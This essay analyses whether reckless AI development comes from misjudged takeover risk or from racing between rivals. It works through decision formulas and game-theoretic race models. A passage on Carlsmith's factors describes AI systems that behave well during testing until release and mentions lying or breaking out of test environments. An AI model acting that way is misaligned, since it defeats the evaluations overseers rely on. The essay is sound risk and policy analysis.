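# Misjudged risk and racing as causes of reckless AI development

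## The two explanations and what each predicts

Several leaders of the main artificial intelligence companies have said publicly that AI could end human control over the world, and they continue to build it. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the probability of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 percent. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a companion essay to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares these remarks with the practice of bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance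 of serious structural failure over fifty years.

Many such remarks concern takeover risk, the chance that AI systems gain control that people cannot take back. Development is reckless when a company or government builds or deploys AI at a takeover risk well above what a careful, well-informed actor without rivals would accept. The two usual explanations correspond to parts of this definition. The actor may be badly informed and underestimate the risk, or it may have rivals and fear that they would win if it held back.

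Better tests and clearer evidence can correct a developer's misjudgment of the risk. They do much less for a developer who already sees the danger and keeps going because a competitor might not stop. That developer needs some assurance that the competitor will stop too, such as an agreement with inspections.

### Misjudged risk

An actor misjudges the risk when it estimates the risk of takeover to be lower than the available evidence warrants. A developer who put the risk at 1 percent when the evidence supported 20 percent has misjudged it, even if nothing goes wrong. Misjudgment is hard to prove because experts disagree widely about what the evidence supports.

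*Making Sense of the Death Race* makes a fairly full case for this explanation. It grants that competition plays some part, but puts more weight on ordinary psychology. Founders of bold companies tend to overrate their chances, and people who regularly discuss double-digit estimates of doom with colleagues get used to them. The essay also suggests that some executives do not quite believe what they say, accepting the argument in the abstract but never picturing their own families dead. Inventors have died of such optimism fairly often. The Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier, for example, was killed by one of his own experimental engines in 1930.

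A simpler reason governments may err is complacency. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it may lead states to underestimate the risk of AI escaping control. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, does not yet exist, and they expect policymakers with no direct experience of it to dismiss it as science fiction.

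The mathematician Olle Häggström will have none of this where company leaders are concerned. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calls the idea that they are unaware of the risk "untenable", given how often they have talked about it, and offers four other reasons for their conduct:

- the thought that someone else will build the technology if they do not;
- a belief inside each company that humanity needs that company to get there first;
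- a macho "we can handle it" culture;
- short-term company and market incentives.

The objection counts against ignorance as an explanation but not against underestimation, since a person can talk about extinction constantly and still put its probability too low. The third item on Häggström's list is also a form of misjudged risk, because a team that overrates its ability to control its systems underrates the danger from them.

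### Races, enmity and comparable stakes

A race is a contest in which taking more care lowers an actor's chance of finishing first. Testing takes engineers' time away from making the system more capable, so a rival who skips the tests pulls ahead. How much this matters depends on how the actor feels about losing. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes this feeling in a model of competing development teams and calls it enmity. Enmity is how bad a rival's safe victory looks to an actor, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as catastrophe). Comparable stakes is the case of high enmity, where losing looks about as bad as an AI takeover.

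People sometimes reason this way about states. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials in an AI race might likewise tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

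*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives a numerical example of such a choice. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China builds superintelligence instead, which would end in either loss of control or decisive Chinese military superiority. If Washington rates those two outcomes as equally bad, building carries a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome and waiting carries a 20 percent chance, so a state that cares above all about its own survival builds, without having misread the risk. (This assumes that building first removes the Chinese danger altogether.) Katzke and Futerman place the physicist Arthur Compton at the low end of the scale of enmity. Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance that an atomic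 test might ignite the atmosphere. His enmity was low in the sense that he rated even a Nazi victory as far better than the end of humanity.

### A decision formula

A small formula shows how either cause can change an actor's choice between going fast and going carefully while a rival is also building. A safe victory is worth 1 to the actor, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, and a takeover is worth 0, no matter whose system causes it.

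Value of going fast = qF(1 − pF) + (1 − qF)(1 − pR)(1 − e)

Value of going carefully = qC(1 − pC) + (1 − qC)(1 − pR)(1 − e)

Here q is the chance of finishing first, p is the takeover risk if the actor wins, and pR is the rival's takeover risk. F and C mark the fast and careful courses. The first half of each line covers futures where the actor wins and keeps control of its system. The second half covers futures where the rival wins and keeps control, with their value reduced by enmity. In a race, qC is smaller than qF.

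In this example, an actor has a 0.7 chance of winning if it goes fast and a 0.3 chance if it goes carefully. The true takeover risk is 0.4 if the actor wins by going fast or if its rival wins, and 0.05 if the actor wins by going carefully. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. With low enmity (e = 0.2) and accurate beliefs, going fast is worth (0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.564. Going carefully is worth 0.621, so the actor goes carefully. The table changes one assumption at a time.

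| What the actor believes pF and pR to be | Enmity | Value of going fast | Value of going carefully | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (accurate) | 0.2 | 0.564 | 0.621 | careful |
| 0.1 (too low) | 0.2 | 0.846 | 0.789 | fast |
| 0.4 (accurate) | 1 | 0.42 | 0.285 | fast |

The second actor is mistaken and the third is not, but an onlooker sees both move fast, so speed alone is not evidence for either explanation. An actor can also be partly mistaken and partly hostile.

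At an enmity of 0.2, the actor switches to going fast once it believes the risk (its own and the rival's) is below 25 percent. With accurate beliefs, it switches once enmity passes about 0.44. So a race can produce recklessness even when the stakes are not fully comparable; in this example, it is enough that losing looks a bit less than half as bad as a takeover. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) has a stronger result. In its model, several players choose how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology that gives the least restricted player an edge. They can end up developing it recklessly even when all of them value winning much less than they fear being wiped out. Money can also drive firms to race recklessly. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, firms in a large enough market race toward artificial general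 intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) even though reaching it has negative expected value.

In the second half of each line, the rival's safety and the actor's enmity appear only multiplied together. An actor who thinks the rival's system will probably escape control therefore expects little good from the rival's victory, and behaves much like an actor who hates the rival. If pR rises from 0.4 to 0.7 in the first row of the table, the actor goes fast at an enmity of only 0.2. Distrust among AI companies has often been doubt about a rival's safety. Häggström recounts how OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and how Anthropic and then xAI grew out of distrust of OpenAI.

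The formula above still holds if a catastrophe can be arbitrarily bad, although some modellers find it odd to put losing to a rival and losing to a machine on one scale that stops at 1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a safe win the value 1, a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe −C, where C has no upper limit. If C is 0, these payoffs are those of the formula above. If C is larger, rescaling them gives the same formula with an enmity of W/(1 + C), so making the catastrophe worse is the same as lowering the enmity. For example, a state that would find total defeat half as bad as a takeover, measured down from victory, has an enmity of 0.5 on either scale. Roussel and colleagues also stress that states act on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be, whether or not they are right.

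### The knowing gamble and externality

Two other causes are easily mistaken for these. One is a knowing gamble, in which an actor estimates a risk accurately and accepts it because the prize seems worth it, whether or not there is a rival. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. He set his own at 2 percent, reasoning that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström replies that the figure is dangerous if developers apply it to one product at a time. At 2 percent per release, extinction is more likely than not after 35 releases.

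The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. The calculation counts only the interests of people who already exist. The version posted online opens with Bostrom's warning that judging which timeline is best all things considered would require weighing other important factors. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the push for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

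A knowing gambler counts delay as a loss, but the formula above has no term for delay. Without a rival, the actor is certain to finish first whether it chooses care or speed, so under the formula care is always the better choice. With the numbers in the example, a lone actor who judged the risk accurately would choose speed only if delay reduced the value of a careful victory by more than about 37 percent. If Bostrom is right, a careful and well-informed actor without rivals might accept a very high risk, and development at that risk would not count as reckless. Calling it reckless therefore assumes a view about how bad delay is.

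An externality is the part of the harm from a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Pollution is the textbook case. Häggström gives the example of a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether he can jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

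Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, show how safety work can increase the risk to society when some of the harm from a disaster is an externality, falling on people other than the developer. Even a selfish developer would not deploy a plainly dangerous system, because the developer would also suffer from the disaster. A developer would deploy a very safe system, but it would do little harm. The "dangerous valley" is the range between these two, where a system is safe enough for its developer to deploy but not safe enough for society.

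Suppose, for illustration, that a developer gains 1 from a successful launch and loses 9 in a disaster, while society gains 1 and loses 99. The developer will launch at any risk below 10 percent, but society would want to wait until the risk fell below 1 percent. Safety research that lowers the risk from 20 percent to 5 percent then raises the danger people face from zero to 5 percent, because the developer now launches the system. Guest and colleagues assume that the developer judges the risk fairly accurately, though they add that a developer may also enter the valley (here, risks between 1 and 10 percent) unwittingly. They suggest licences that let a regulator block a launch, and limits on how many actors can launch alone.

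Externalities give a developer less reason to risk an AI takeover than to pollute, because a takeover would harm the developer too. But a developer may still consider only its own death and profit and ignore nearly everything else, so a gamble can look good to the developer even if it would look terrible to the rest of the world.

### An early list of reasons for deployment

Joseph Carlsmith brought most of these causes together in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), before the present race began. He asked why anyone would release an AI system that will in fact seek power against its makers' wishes. After all, people do not board aircraft that crash all the time, and the makers of a doomsday virus have strong reasons to keep it locked up.

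Carlsmith divides the decision into what the decision-makers believe about the system and what they stand to gain or lose. The accuracy of their beliefs depends on how hard they looked for problems, how good their tests are, how well they can foresee the conditions of real use, and whether they have seen such problems before. Reasons for release include profit, power, prestige, the wish to cure diseases or solve other social problems, the thrill of discovery, the need to keep up with a competitor, and the wish to stop someone else from releasing a similar system first. Reasons against release include the risk of lawsuits and lost customers, fear for themselves and their families, and concern for everyone else. Some of the gains are available even if the system is dangerous. A company can profit for a while from a system that later turns against it, or may expect to contain the problems when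 they arise.

Misjudged risk belongs to the first half of this scheme, and the race, the gamble and the externality belong to the second. Carlsmith then singles out four factors that make a bad release more likely.

The first explanation is externality combined with competition. Each release may add only a little to the total danger, so no single developer feels responsible for much, but the small risks add up across many developers. Competition can escalate as one side's shortcut pushes the other to take a bigger one. Carlsmith expects that in some cases actors may knowingly accept a substantial risk of their own death or permanent loss of power, as people have long done for glory, nation or cause. But Carlsmith does not treat a race to the bottom as inevitable. Drug companies also compete to be first, yet regulation, liability and market pressure keep their safety standards up.

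The number of actors also matters. The more companies and governments can build such systems, the more likely it is that one of them is overconfident or indifferent. Later writers, including Rendall and colleagues, call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the one with the most optimistic estimate tends to decide for all. A modest spread of honest errors is then enough to produce recklessness, even if the average estimate is right.

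Carlsmith's third factor is usefulness. No company would release a household robot that kills the cat, so the systems to worry about are those that perform well in testing. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and could develop vaccines, clean energy and military strategies in return for food and entertainment. If there were a pandemic and a rival was arming, someone would put the chimpanzees to work despite any suspicions about them.

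The last factor is deception. A system that has a goal its makers did not intend, and understands that it is being tested, has reason to behave well until release. Even diligent people can then misjudge the risk, because their evidence is misleading.

### What each explanation predicts

If misjudgment drives recklessness, credible evidence of danger should produce restraint, even without an agreement. The mistaken actor in the second row of the table goes fast only because it puts the risk at 10 percent. If it is convinced that the risk is above 25 percent, it slows down whatever its rival does.

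If racing drives recklessness, we would expect actors to admit the danger and ask for joint limits while they keep racing. The actor with an enmity of 1 already believes the true figure of 40 percent, and it would not slow down alone until the risk from its own system passed about 59 percent, so even alarming news may not change its behavior. But suppose an agreement makes both sides careful, cuts the takeover risk to 5 percent whoever wins, and gives each side an even chance of winning. The hostile actor should sign, because the agreement is worth 0.475 to it and racing is worth 0.42. Katzke and Futerman describe the United States and China as being in a similar position, where each would prefer that neither built superintelligence but would build it if the other did. An actor that expects to lose its lead under the agreement will be less willing to sign. In the example, the hostile actor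 refuses once its chance of winning under the agreement falls below about 44 percent.

Whether an actor asks for joint limits is a weaker test of which cause is at work than how it responds to evidence. A mistaken actor with low enmity also gains from an agreement on joint limits, but by its own estimate it gains almost nothing (0.855 against 0.846), and any trouble in the negotiations would put it off. An actor that knowingly gambles has no use for an agreement that brings delay, and would carry on even if every rival stopped. An actor that takes risks because the harm falls on others should respond more to licences and liability, which make it pay for that harm, than to new evidence about it.

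Evidence of danger may not correct people's misjudgment of risk if they misread it. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to give "warning shots", such as lying or breaking out of a test environment, but doubts that these will be enough. Developers may train away the visible misbehaviour without removing its cause, and more capable systems may misbehave less often where anyone can see it. A developer who carries on after a warning may therefore be racing, or may believe that the problem has gone away. To tell which, we need to know how large the developer thought the risk was after the warning.

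Citing rivals is also weak evidence that competition drives a developer's choices. *Making Sense of the Death Race* points out that people at AI companies now often cite China, but that this was not the reason people gave when OpenAI began. It adds that someone who truly thought both outcomes horrible would at least raise the idea of an international treaty. By that standard, the racing explanation gained some support in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth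 of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

This is close to what the racing explanation predicts, including that the work continues in the meantime. But most of the signers do not decide what their companies release, and they asked for the means to slow down later, not for a limit now. The statement also includes no probability, so a signer who thinks the risk is 2 percent and one who thinks it is 40 percent could both have signed it.

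## Models of races between actors who know the risk

In a formal model, game theorists can give every actor a correct estimate of the risk and then see whether rivalry alone makes them reckless. This is harder to judge from public warnings, which rarely show how large their signers think the danger is.

### How much risk would an actor without rivals accept?

We can judge recklessness against the risk that a careful actor without rivals would accept. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) calculates this benchmark for human extinction. In its model, a single planner decides for everybody. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI and by 10 percent with it, but AI also brings a one-time chance that everyone dies. The planner chooses AI if the value of life with AI, multiplied by the chance of surviving its arrival, exceeds the value of life without AI.

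The answer depends mostly on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing has a ceiling, and the average American is already fairly close to it. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner would accept.

| γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
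|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, but longer lives justify a much larger one. In the last column, AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, so the planner can weigh years gained directly against years lost. Bostrom uses much the same reasoning when he compares superintelligence to risky surgery.

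The results are also sensitive to the size of the risk. In a simpler version of the model, the planner chooses how many years to run an AI that brings 10 percent growth and a constant yearly risk of extinction. If γ is 1 and the risk is 1 percent a year, the planner runs it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one in three chance of killing them all. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the planner never runs it.

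So the benchmark can lie anywhere from under 2 percent to over 90 percent, and people who agree on the size of the risk can still disagree about whether accepting it is reckless. Two features of the model probably make these figures too high. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though many people would think it much worse. The model also gives the planner no option to wait. Jones points out that it may be best to delay while safety work lowers the risk, and to apply such cutoffs only when further waiting would not help. In a race, an actor that waits could lose to a rival, and this pressure can push the risk above the benchmark.

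### Skimping on safety to finish first

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team without rivals would take every precaution, because the only drawback of precautions is lost speed. The risk without a race is therefore zero, and any risk the model produces comes from the race.

Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. The payoffs are the same as in the decision formula above, where e is enmity.

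The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 2, skill can put one team up to 2 points ahead of another, while dropping every precaution gains a team only 1 point. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own, under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. One example has two teams with the highest enmity, 1, and a μ of 2.

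Suppose that neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each then has an even chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has just made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

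s × e / μ = 1/2, which gives s = μ / 2e.

With these numbers, both teams choose a safety level s of 1, which means they take every precaution, even though each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe. If skill mattered less and μ were 1, they would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster would be 50 percent.

If each team instead knows its own capability but not its rival's, a weak team knows that it will probably lose. Precautions matter to it only if it wins, so it gives up most of them to improve its chances. Somewhat stronger teams must then give up some of theirs to stay ahead. In equilibrium, a team of capability c chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. When the enmity e is 1, a team of capability 1 takes half the possible precautions and a team of capability 0.2 takes a tenth of them. The average risk of disaster is 33 percent.

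If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level, s, depends on the size of its lead, Δ. The team behind can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, and losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is its enmity toward the leader. The leader has to lower s until its rival no longer gains by winning, which happens at s = Δ/e. Against a rival with an enmity of 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.3 and causes a disaster 70 percent of the time. A leader with a lead of 1 can be perfectly safe. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42 percent.

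The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is always safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that knows its position can see when caution no longer serves it. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting corners, and a leader that sees a rival just behind has to cut them to stay ahead. A team that doesn't know its position has to choose one safety level for every position it might be in, including those where it would have won comfortably without cutting corners.

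This result concerns knowledge of capabilities. It does not imply that people should know less about the risk of disaster, which every team in the model knows exactly. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams knew almost nothing about capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Companies that can test each other's released products know much more.

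Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams instead of two, each is less likely to win, and because only the winner's precautions matter, each takes fewer of them. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

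Two teams that don't know either team's capability stay perfectly safe until enmity exceeds half of μ, but if both capabilities are public, any enmity above zero creates some danger. In that case, with a μ of 2 and an enmity of 0.1, the average risk is about 5 percent, which is more than Jones's planner would accept for fast growth alone when γ is 2 or 3.

Teams can lower enmity by sharing the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to this model a pledge by each team to give part of its winnings to good causes. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2 each pledge half, and that seeing money go to those causes counts as 20 percent as bad as a disaster. The pledges make losing less bad for each team, as if enmity had fallen to 0.56. With public capabilities, the risk drops from 42 percent to 25 percent, and each team's expected payoff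 rises from 0.29 to 0.49. Two well-informed racers should therefore want to sign, as long as the pledge binds neither until both have signed. This fits the prediction that actors who know the risk will ask for joint limits.

### Do the stakes have to be comparable?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) sets out the model behind *Competitively Irresponsible*, which requires very little enmity between the players. Each player decides how loosely to restrict a dangerous technology. Beyond some threshold of looseness, the technology causes a catastrophe for everyone. The players don't know where the threshold is, only how likely each level of looseness is to cross it. The loosest player's choice sets the risk for all. If there is no catastrophe, the players use the technology in a contest, where looser restrictions make a player stronger. A catastrophe is worth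 −1, losing the contest 0, and winning it v.

In this game no player will stay more careful than its rivals. The player with the loosest restrictions determines the risk, so a player with tighter ones can gain strength without adding any risk by loosening them until it catches up. Polborn proves that in any pure-strategy equilibrium (one where nobody chooses at random) all players end up with the same level of restriction, even if some want to win far more than others. A cautious company in such a race would therefore choose the same restrictions as a reckless one. Which levels can last depends only on how much the keenest player wants to win, because that player is the first to be tempted to loosen further.

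Polborn works out an example in which the risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen. For two players, the least dangerous equilibrium has a catastrophe risk of

αv / (αv + 4 + 2v),

where α measures how decisive a small advantage is. When α is 3, a player whose technology is 10 percent stronger wins 57 percent of the time. When α is 30, it wins 95 percent of the time.

When winning is worth only a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, v is 0.1 and enmity is about 0.09 on the scale used here. In that case, the risk is still 7 percent when α is 3 and 42 percent when α is 30. A lone developer in the same position would take no risk.

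Players can therefore race recklessly even if they care far more about survival than about victory. One player may accept a small extra risk for a large extra chance of winning. Its rival then does the same, and the small risks add up. If a slight edge decides the winner, the players may not settle at any level of restraint. Polborn shows that for any positive v, however small, maximum recklessness is the only equilibrium when α is high enough.

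Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium, because once a rival has dropped every restriction, a player that keeps its own loses strength without making anyone safer. The figures of 7 and 42 percent assume that the players coordinate on the best outcome available to them.

Much then depends on how decisive a small lead in AI would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that it would be very decisive. Progress may be gradual enough that an actor would need AI many steps ahead of its rivals' to dominate them. A rival falling behind could also steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre running it. Nobody has measured α for AI, but if it were 1, the risk in the example would be only about 2 percent.

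Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Polborn also finds that the risk is highest with two players. With v at 0.1 and α at 30, going from two players to five lowers the risk from 42 percent to 32 percent. The results differ because the models treat losers differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a loser's recklessness is harmless, so a team with many rivals worries less about its own. In Polborn's game, the least careful player endangers everyone whether or not it wins, and when there are many rivals, being slightly less careful is less likely to win the race. Merging AI projects would reduce the risk in most versions of the older model but could raise it in Polborn's, unless only one project remained.

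### Deploying before the rival does

In the models described so far, each actor chooses its precautions once. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, instead models the choice of when to deploy. Two players are developing artificial general intelligence, and either can deploy it at any time. The chance that the AI is safe, s, starts at zero and rises with time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the AI is safe, whoever deployed it takes a prize, V, and in the simplest case the other player gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a loss, D. Deployment has a cost, I.

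A player expects a payoff of sV − (1 − s)D − I if it deploys first and −(1 − s)D if its rival does. The shared ruin term, (1 − s)D, is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. Deploying first is therefore better than being second whenever V is above I/s, however large D is. But deploying is better than neither player deploying only when V is above (I + (1 − s)D)/s. In the range between these two values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", each player rushes to deploy a system that it expects to leave it worse off.

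In a made-up example of the trap, deployment costs 10, ruin costs each player 100, and safety research has raised s to 0.5. The suicide region then covers prizes from 20 to 120. If the prize is 60, deploying has an expected value of −30 and letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −50, so the player deploys. If ruin cost 1,000 instead, the lower limit would stay at 20 and the upper limit would rise to 1,020. A worse catastrophe therefore enlarges the region without deterring anyone. With a prize of 60, the players would still race, even though losing the race would be only about 6 percent as bad as ruin.

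This works only because the rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system. If neither player ever deployed, both would get 0 instead of −30 or −50. If both waited until s reached 0.9, the one that deployed could expect a gain of 34 and the other a loss of 10. If s reaches 0.5 after seven years, it would reach 0.9 after about 23. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that a rival will accelerate by default. A player that could count on its rival to wait would have good reason to wait too. In a variant that Tan calls the Saviour's Trap, each player also believes that its own system is safer.

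Tan concludes that a "warning shot", meaning a limited AI disaster, would not slow the race by itself, because it would only raise the players' estimate of D, the damage from a catastrophe. The equations support a narrower conclusion. D cancels out, so expecting a worse catastrophe does not change the players' choices. But s, the chance of safe deployment, does not cancel out, because a lower s makes the prize less likely. If a disaster convinced both players that they probably could not control the system, and their estimate of s fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the lower limit of the suicide region would rise from 20 to 100, and a prize of 60 would no longer be enough to make either of them race.

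Sharing the prize helps here too. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the second player about 45 percent of the prize would remove the reason to deploy too early.

A more recent model allows the players to slow down and speed up again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms that know the risk choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate regardless of what they do. The danger grows as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of safety, though each further step adds no more danger than the last. The paper describes a "pacing profile", in which a firm that is behind always races. The leader races to a certain distance beyond safety and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Firms that are level with each other both pause, unless they are too far beyond safety, in which case both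 race. Under some conditions on the risk and on how heavily firms discount the future, the only equilibrium outcome is that both firms race for ever.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. A promise not to race therefore won't hold unless someone can enforce it. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to race if the other races and to hold back if the other holds back. Mutual restraint can then last without punishment, provided that each side is confident enough that the other will hold back.

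Advocates of racing usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. On this view, the winner would dominate the world, so racing is attractive if the rival holds back and necessary if it does not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs of this game in three steps. The table shows one side's payoffs in each situation, along with those Katzke and Futerman use in *The Manhattan Trap*. The numbers are meant to show only the order of preference.

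| Version | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Victory may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Borderline |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Trust dilemma |
| *The Manhattan Trap* | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Trust dilemma |

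The case for assigning a lower value to a mutual race is that AI could go badly wrong in several largely independent ways. Besides a takeover by misaligned systems, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a slow breakdown of social institutions and a gradual handover of power to machines. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what its developers intend would deal only with the takeover. A race also makes safety research less useful, because a test that reveals danger does little good if stopping would mean losing the race.

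But the second row of the table is still a prisoner's dilemma, because making a mutual race more dangerous does not remove the temptation to race alone. The game changes only when racing alone becomes less attractive than mutual restraint, which requires the lone racer to face the danger too.

Katzke and Futerman use the assumptions of advocates of racing to argue that a state that wants above all to survive should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence. Superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its makers would be most likely to lose control of it. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of its owner. A rival that saw such a victory coming might attack first. Even if the state kept control of the system, a few officials or executives would have the means to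 overthrow its constitution. Roussel and colleagues also think self-interest could lead to a moratorium.

Let h be the value a state places on a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, on a scale where victory is worth 1 and a takeover is worth 0. A state that races alone wins, but keeps control only with probability 1 − p, where p is the takeover risk. If its rival is holding back, racing is the better choice only if 1 − p is greater than h. A state that values a world without superintelligence at 0.9 will be tempted to race alone if the risk is below 10 percent, and will prefer mutual restraint if it is higher. A state that expects victory to bring a paradise, and so values a world without superintelligence at only 0.5, will be tempted at any risk below 50 percent. Two states with the same values can see themselves as playing different games because they disagree about p.

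A model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, researchers at the RAND Corporation, has a similar threshold. As Tan summarises it, the race starts as a prisoner's dilemma, but mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

In a trust dilemma, restraint is the better choice for each side if it is confident enough that the other will also hold back. With the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, the chance that the rival is holding back has to be above 11 percent. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, it has to be above 33 percent. These thresholds are only as reliable as the payoffs used to calculate them, but they support Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. In a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect inspections would fail without penalties.

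People who see the race as a prisoner's dilemma have two good replies. First, the payoffs in the table are for whole countries, but leaders and companies make the decisions, and they may gain much more from winning than their fellow citizens would. Second, even in a trust dilemma, both sides race if each expects the other to. *The Manhattan Trap* itself gives an example of a state that rationally builds superintelligence because it fears that China will if it doesn't. Tan makes a similar point about RAND's model, which describes the choice before a race begins. Once the race has started, a player no longer chooses between racing and mutual restraint.

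Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and they take no position on what a state should do if one were. In 2025 they argued that the world was not yet in a race to artificial general intelligence, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were freely available. A state that starts racing because it thinks a race is inevitable may well convince its rival of the same thing. Their argument is most persuasive before racing starts, and it weakens with every year that each side can point to the other's progress.

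For telling the two causes of recklessness apart, it matters little which game this is. Well-informed actors can end up racing in either.

### From models to real actors

These models show that an actor can develop AI recklessly without misjudging the risk. Every player knows the odds, and many still accept risks of 30 or 40 percent that they would refuse if they were alone. This can happen when enmity is high, when small advantages decide the contest, or when a rival will deploy a dangerous system whatever the player does.

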